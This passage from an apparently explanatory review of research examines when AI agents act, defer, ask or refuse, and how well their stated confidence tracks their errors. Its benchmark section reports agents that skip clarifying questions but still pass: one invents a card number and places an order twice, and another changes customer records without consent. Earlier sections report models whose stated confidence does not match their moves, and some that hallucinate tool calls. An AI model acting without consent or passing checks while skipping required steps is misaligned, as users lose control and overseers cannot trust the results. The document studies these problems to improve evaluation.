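The inferred beliefs are less certain than the thresholds. The method assumes that removing the hint changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, but a prompt with less information might also make the model more cautious. The inferred belief is also unstable for models that respond weakly to the hint. With 250 scenarios, a deferral rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the rate falls by only 1 point for every 5 points of accuracy, an error of that size shifts the inferred belief by about 16 points. Testers who can also get the model to state its confidence should check whether it agrees with the inferred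 belief.

### Prompts and training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to the 75% threshold. The table shows how often each model chose the option, acting or deferring, with the lower loss.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Hint and costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Hint and more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Hint, costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

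The prompts without costs are a weak comparison because no model could know which threshold the researchers intended. Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason at length, which is a more useful result.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that applied the cost rule to the accuracy given in the hint. Afterwards it made the lower-cost choice in 98–100% of cases, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on. Without the hint, the rate fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

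Even 84% overstates how well the model did, because the average includes cases where a rough guess at its accuracy is enough. For example, if a mistake is 50 times as bad as deferring, the model should defer whenever its accuracy is below 98%. When a mistake was 4 times as bad, the score without the hint was 48–68%. Fine-tuning had taught the model to apply the rule for when to defer, but not to recognise when its predictions were likely to be wrong.

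One remedy is to estimate the agent's chance of being right separately and put it in the prompt. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, did this for an agent that can answer a factual question from memory or search first. They asked the model for its confidence and recalibrated the figure with isotonic regression, which cut calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. They then told the agent the corrected figure and how much a search would reduce its reward. If searching reduces the reward by a tenth and leads to a right answer 80% of the time, the agent should search whenever its chance of answering correctly from memory is below 0.72. Ding and colleagues report that agents made better trade-offs with this information than without it, and that ordinary reinforcement learning didn't teach them to adjust in the same way. The low calibration error doesn't by itself show that the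 agent searched on the right questions.

Training a model on decisions can also make its confidence a less reliable basis for a threshold. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose between answering, calling a tool, asking the user and saying that it couldn't help. Its accuracy rose from 69.4% to 72.5%. But the share of its wrong decisions made with low uncertainty rose from 34.5% to 70.2%, so a threshold would have caught far fewer of them.

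Zhou and colleagues changed the reward to prevent this. A right decision now earns more when the model assigns higher probability to its right decisions than to its wrong ones. Accuracy reached 80.8%, and right and wrong decisions became easier to tell apart by their probabilities, but the model hallucinated more tool calls than after ordinary training (17.8% against 5.7%). Anyone who retrains an agent to ask at better moments should therefore check that its confidence still separates right decisions from wrong ones.

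### A data panel that changes the decision but hardly moves the forecast

The text an agent reads before deciding can change its action while barely changing the probability it states. Aggarwal asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a 50-50 chance. Each model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nothing could settle the question. The 40 cases were dated after the models' training data ended.

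When Aggarwal asked the question without added data, the models answered in 6.5% of cases. Adding two past prices raised this to 14.8%, and adding a full panel of technical indicators raised it to 54.0%. When the panel belonged to a different company, the models answered in 3.5% of cases. The average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points, so a test of the probabilities alone would have found little change.

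The result depends heavily on what counts as acting. Aggarwal counted every answer, including a forecast of 52%. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% count, the figure with the full panel drops from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the answers were therefore cautious, and a client who reads "52%" learns nearly as much about the uncertainty as one who reads a refusal. The larger figure matters if even a cautious answer has consequences, for example if another program places an order based on which side of 50% the forecast falls.

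In a second experiment with 24 market events, the models answered in 24.5% of cases with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. They answered in 38.3% of cases when the technical indicators were replaced with values from another date, and in 36.8% when every number was replaced. The models could not have detected these substitutions, so even a perfect reasoner would treat the false panels like the real ones. The comparison still shows that the panel's effect didn't depend on any real information in its numbers.

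Three Claude models produced most of this effect. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 4.2% with the short panel to 62.5% with the full one, and the other two also rose sharply. Four models never answered, although one of them, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly gave output that the scoring program couldn't read. Three answered nearly every time with either panel, and the remaining two changed little.

The pattern also depended on the questions. On a separate set about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, Claude Opus 4.8 answered 86.1% of the time with the full panel, compared with 12.5% in the second experiment, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 45.8% to zero. The weather questions are the weakest part of this set because their panels included a real rain forecast. Such a forecast has some value even ten days ahead, so a model that repeated it may have been right to answer. Aggarwal had no outcomes to check this against.

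The models could usually recognise the problem when asked about it first. When told to judge, before choosing what to do, whether the share-price question could be answered, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time with the full panel, and then almost never answered it. This instruction cut the overall figure from 54.0% to 10.2% and did not measurably hurt performance on questions that the data could settle. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut the figure only to 47.6%, so the extra words alone don't explain the drop. A similar prompt for an office assistant would have it say, before choosing an action, whether anything in the calendar or mailbox shows which meeting the user means.

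Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline, using 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins and timers. It then answered none of the original 40 share-price questions. But when the required output format left no room for reasoning, it often called a search tool that couldn't help, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell sharply. One model trained on a slightly different dataset answered all 48 unpredictable questions about cryptocurrency and weather. Because behaviour can depend on the output format, an agent that passes a test with free-form replies should be retested in the exact format it will use at work.

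### Doubt that misses the mistakes

An agent can also act faithfully on its uncertainty and still ask at the wrong moments if that uncertainty predicts its errors poorly. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person sees a target pattern and the model sees 24 similar pieces. The person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and the model picks a piece to place based on that description.

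GPT-4.1 got 53% of 554 placements right. Its token probabilities averaged 0.97, which gave a calibration error of 0.44. When the researchers separately asked the model for a probability for each piece, the calibration error was 0.15 and average confidence was within about one percentage point of accuracy, but the AUROC was only 0.65.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all held back more often when their probabilities were more spread out, so their behaviour partly followed their uncertainty. But GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Asking whenever uncertainty was high would not have solved the problem, because the spread of the probabilities separated wrong placements from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.55–0.66 across the three models. A rule that flagged the more uncertain half of placements would have caught 57–68% of the wrong ones, but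 also flagged 41–48% of the right ones.

The models' uncertainty rose much more in response to vague instructions than to similar pieces. From the most specific instructions to the vaguest, errors rose from zero to 77%, and uncertainty grew from the equivalent of an even split between three or four pieces to an even split among 16. Adding lookalike pieces to the board raised errors from 19% to 50%, but uncertainty hardly changed, often because the model moved its confidence from the right piece to a lookalike. An office assistant might likewise ask about "my meeting" but miss that two of the user's contacts are called Sam, so a test needs both kinds of ambiguity.

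Poelitz and colleagues also tested whether expressing doubt helps people catch mistakes. They showed 210 people recorded placements, 36% of which were correct, and asked what they would do next.

| What people saw | Accepted wrong placements | Accepted right placements |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 78% | 79% |
| A description of the chosen piece as well | 57% | 79% |
| Description, with doubt added to about half the wrong placements | 36% | 74% |
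| Description, with doubt added when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and the board itself | 30% | 65% |

Well-placed doubt worked almost as well as seeing the board, but it required the researchers to know which placements were wrong. Doubt based on the model's own uncertainty made people reject more correct placements but didn't reliably make them reject more wrong ones. GPT-4.1's confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50 on the placements in the study, which is no better than chance, so a more informative score might do better. Describing the action precisely cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 percentage points and needs no confidence score. For the assistant, that means writing "I'll cancel Tuesday's budget review with Sam and three others" instead of "I'll cancel it".

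### Stated beliefs and moves in a game

Chess in which the royal piece's identity is hidden allows a more direct comparison between what a model states and what it does. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) used a variant in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and a player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for the squares where the opponent's royal piece might be. The game program recorded the true location.

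Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal. If those probabilities had been calibrated, at least 31 of the pieces should have been royal, but only one was. The results were less extreme for GPT-5-mini (2 of 14) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (4 of 8), but these samples are too small to rank the models.

Players capture to win material as well as to take the royal piece, so a capture doesn't always show where the model thinks the royal piece is. When the model had named at least two possible squares for it, 74% of its captures were on a square it hadn't named, and it captured on named squares no more often than expected by chance. In one game, it gave a 70% probability to one square, 20% to another and none to a third, then captured the piece on the third for ordinary tactical reasons. That piece was royal, so the model won, and a test that scored only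 results would have counted this as a success.

Joshi found no method that reliably did better against this opponent than giving every piece an equal probability, even when using a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal records. The study therefore can't show that a better player would have located the piece, but it does show that the model shouldn't have been confident, because it could have answered with equal probabilities.

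The result also depended on how Joshi ran the test. In a follow-up, *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, Joshi (2026) compared the Brier score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities with the score for equal probabilities. In new games with the original set-up, the model's score was worse by 0.053. In a comparison on a single day, the deficit was 0.043 smaller with a rebuilt set-up than with the original. With the rebuilt set-up, a later model, Gemini 3.7, scored slightly better than equal probabilities. Joshi changed six parts of the set-up together, so it isn't clear which one mattered. A tester comparing two versions of an agent should run both with the same prompts, output format and settings.

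Testing isolated positions can also mislead. Joshi's first study found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a valid response for 89% of single positions but only 61% of turns in real games. Evaluators should therefore measure an agent's confidence in its tenth action during a run that has reached that action.

### Scoring the choice at each turn

Many benchmarks check only whether a run ends in the right state, so they can miss an agent's failure to ask a question. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, examined 26 models on conversations that call for tools and classified each reply as calling a tool, asking, refusing or confirming. They use "calibration" to mean choosing the right kind of reply for the situation, and they did not measure probabilities.

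In one set of 200 conversations, the user leaves out a detail at first, so the agent should ask for it. In another set, the tool the agent needs is missing for one turn, so the agent should refuse. The benchmark supplies the missing detail or tool on the next turn. An agent that invented a card number instead of asking can then repeat the call correctly, reach the right final state and pass.

Zhao and colleagues detect this by comparing the pass rate with the share of conversations in which the agent gave the right kind of reply. If passing required that kind of reply, the pass rate could never be higher than that share.

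| Model | Asked about missing detail | Passed | Refused when tool was missing | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-8b | 19.5% | 65.5% | 10.0% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | 36.0% | 40.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% | 66.5% | 45.5% |

xLAM-2-8b, a model specialised in calling tools, has the highest pass rate of these four. Yet in at least 46% of the conversations with a missing detail, it passed without asking. Such behaviour can do damage. In a simulated trading task, the same model called an order function that wasn't available, called it again once it became available, and placed the order twice.

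The share of conversations with the right kind of reply can also mislead, because it counts a question at any turn. An agent that asked something in every conversation would score 100% on requests with missing details, even if it also asked about clear requests. The sorting relies partly on key phrases. The two raters who checked 200 cases were both copies of Claude Opus 4.7, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. However, a recount by turn for seven model families gave the same overall pattern.

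Telling an agent not to call a tool can lower its pass rate. Zhao and colleagues had a program flag suspicious tool calls, withdraw the first flagged call in each conversation, and instruct the model not to call a tool on that turn. This raised the share of conversations with a proper refusal by up to 36 percentage points, depending on the model. But pass rates fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and conversation type, often because the program intervened on a turn where calling a tool was right. Replacing the call with a fixed refusal only on the turn where refusing was correct raised pass rates in 11 of the 12 combinations. Identifying that turn requires the benchmark's labels, which agents don't have in deployment.

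Some actions need approval however confident the agent is, and a written policy then determines whether the agent should have asked. The customer-service policy in τ²-bench requires the user's explicit consent before every change to the database, but the benchmark's score doesn't measure whether the agent obtained it. Using a language model as judge, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 obtained consent before all of its changes, and Qwen3-14B before only 29% of its changes in the airline tasks. Because 36% of Qwen3-14B's airline changes were in runs that passed, more than the 29% made with consent, some passing runs must have included changes the customer hadn't approved. A tester could apply the same check to the office assistant by requiring consent before it cancels any meeting with other guests, and counting each cancellation without consent as an error, even if the assistant picked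 the right meeting.
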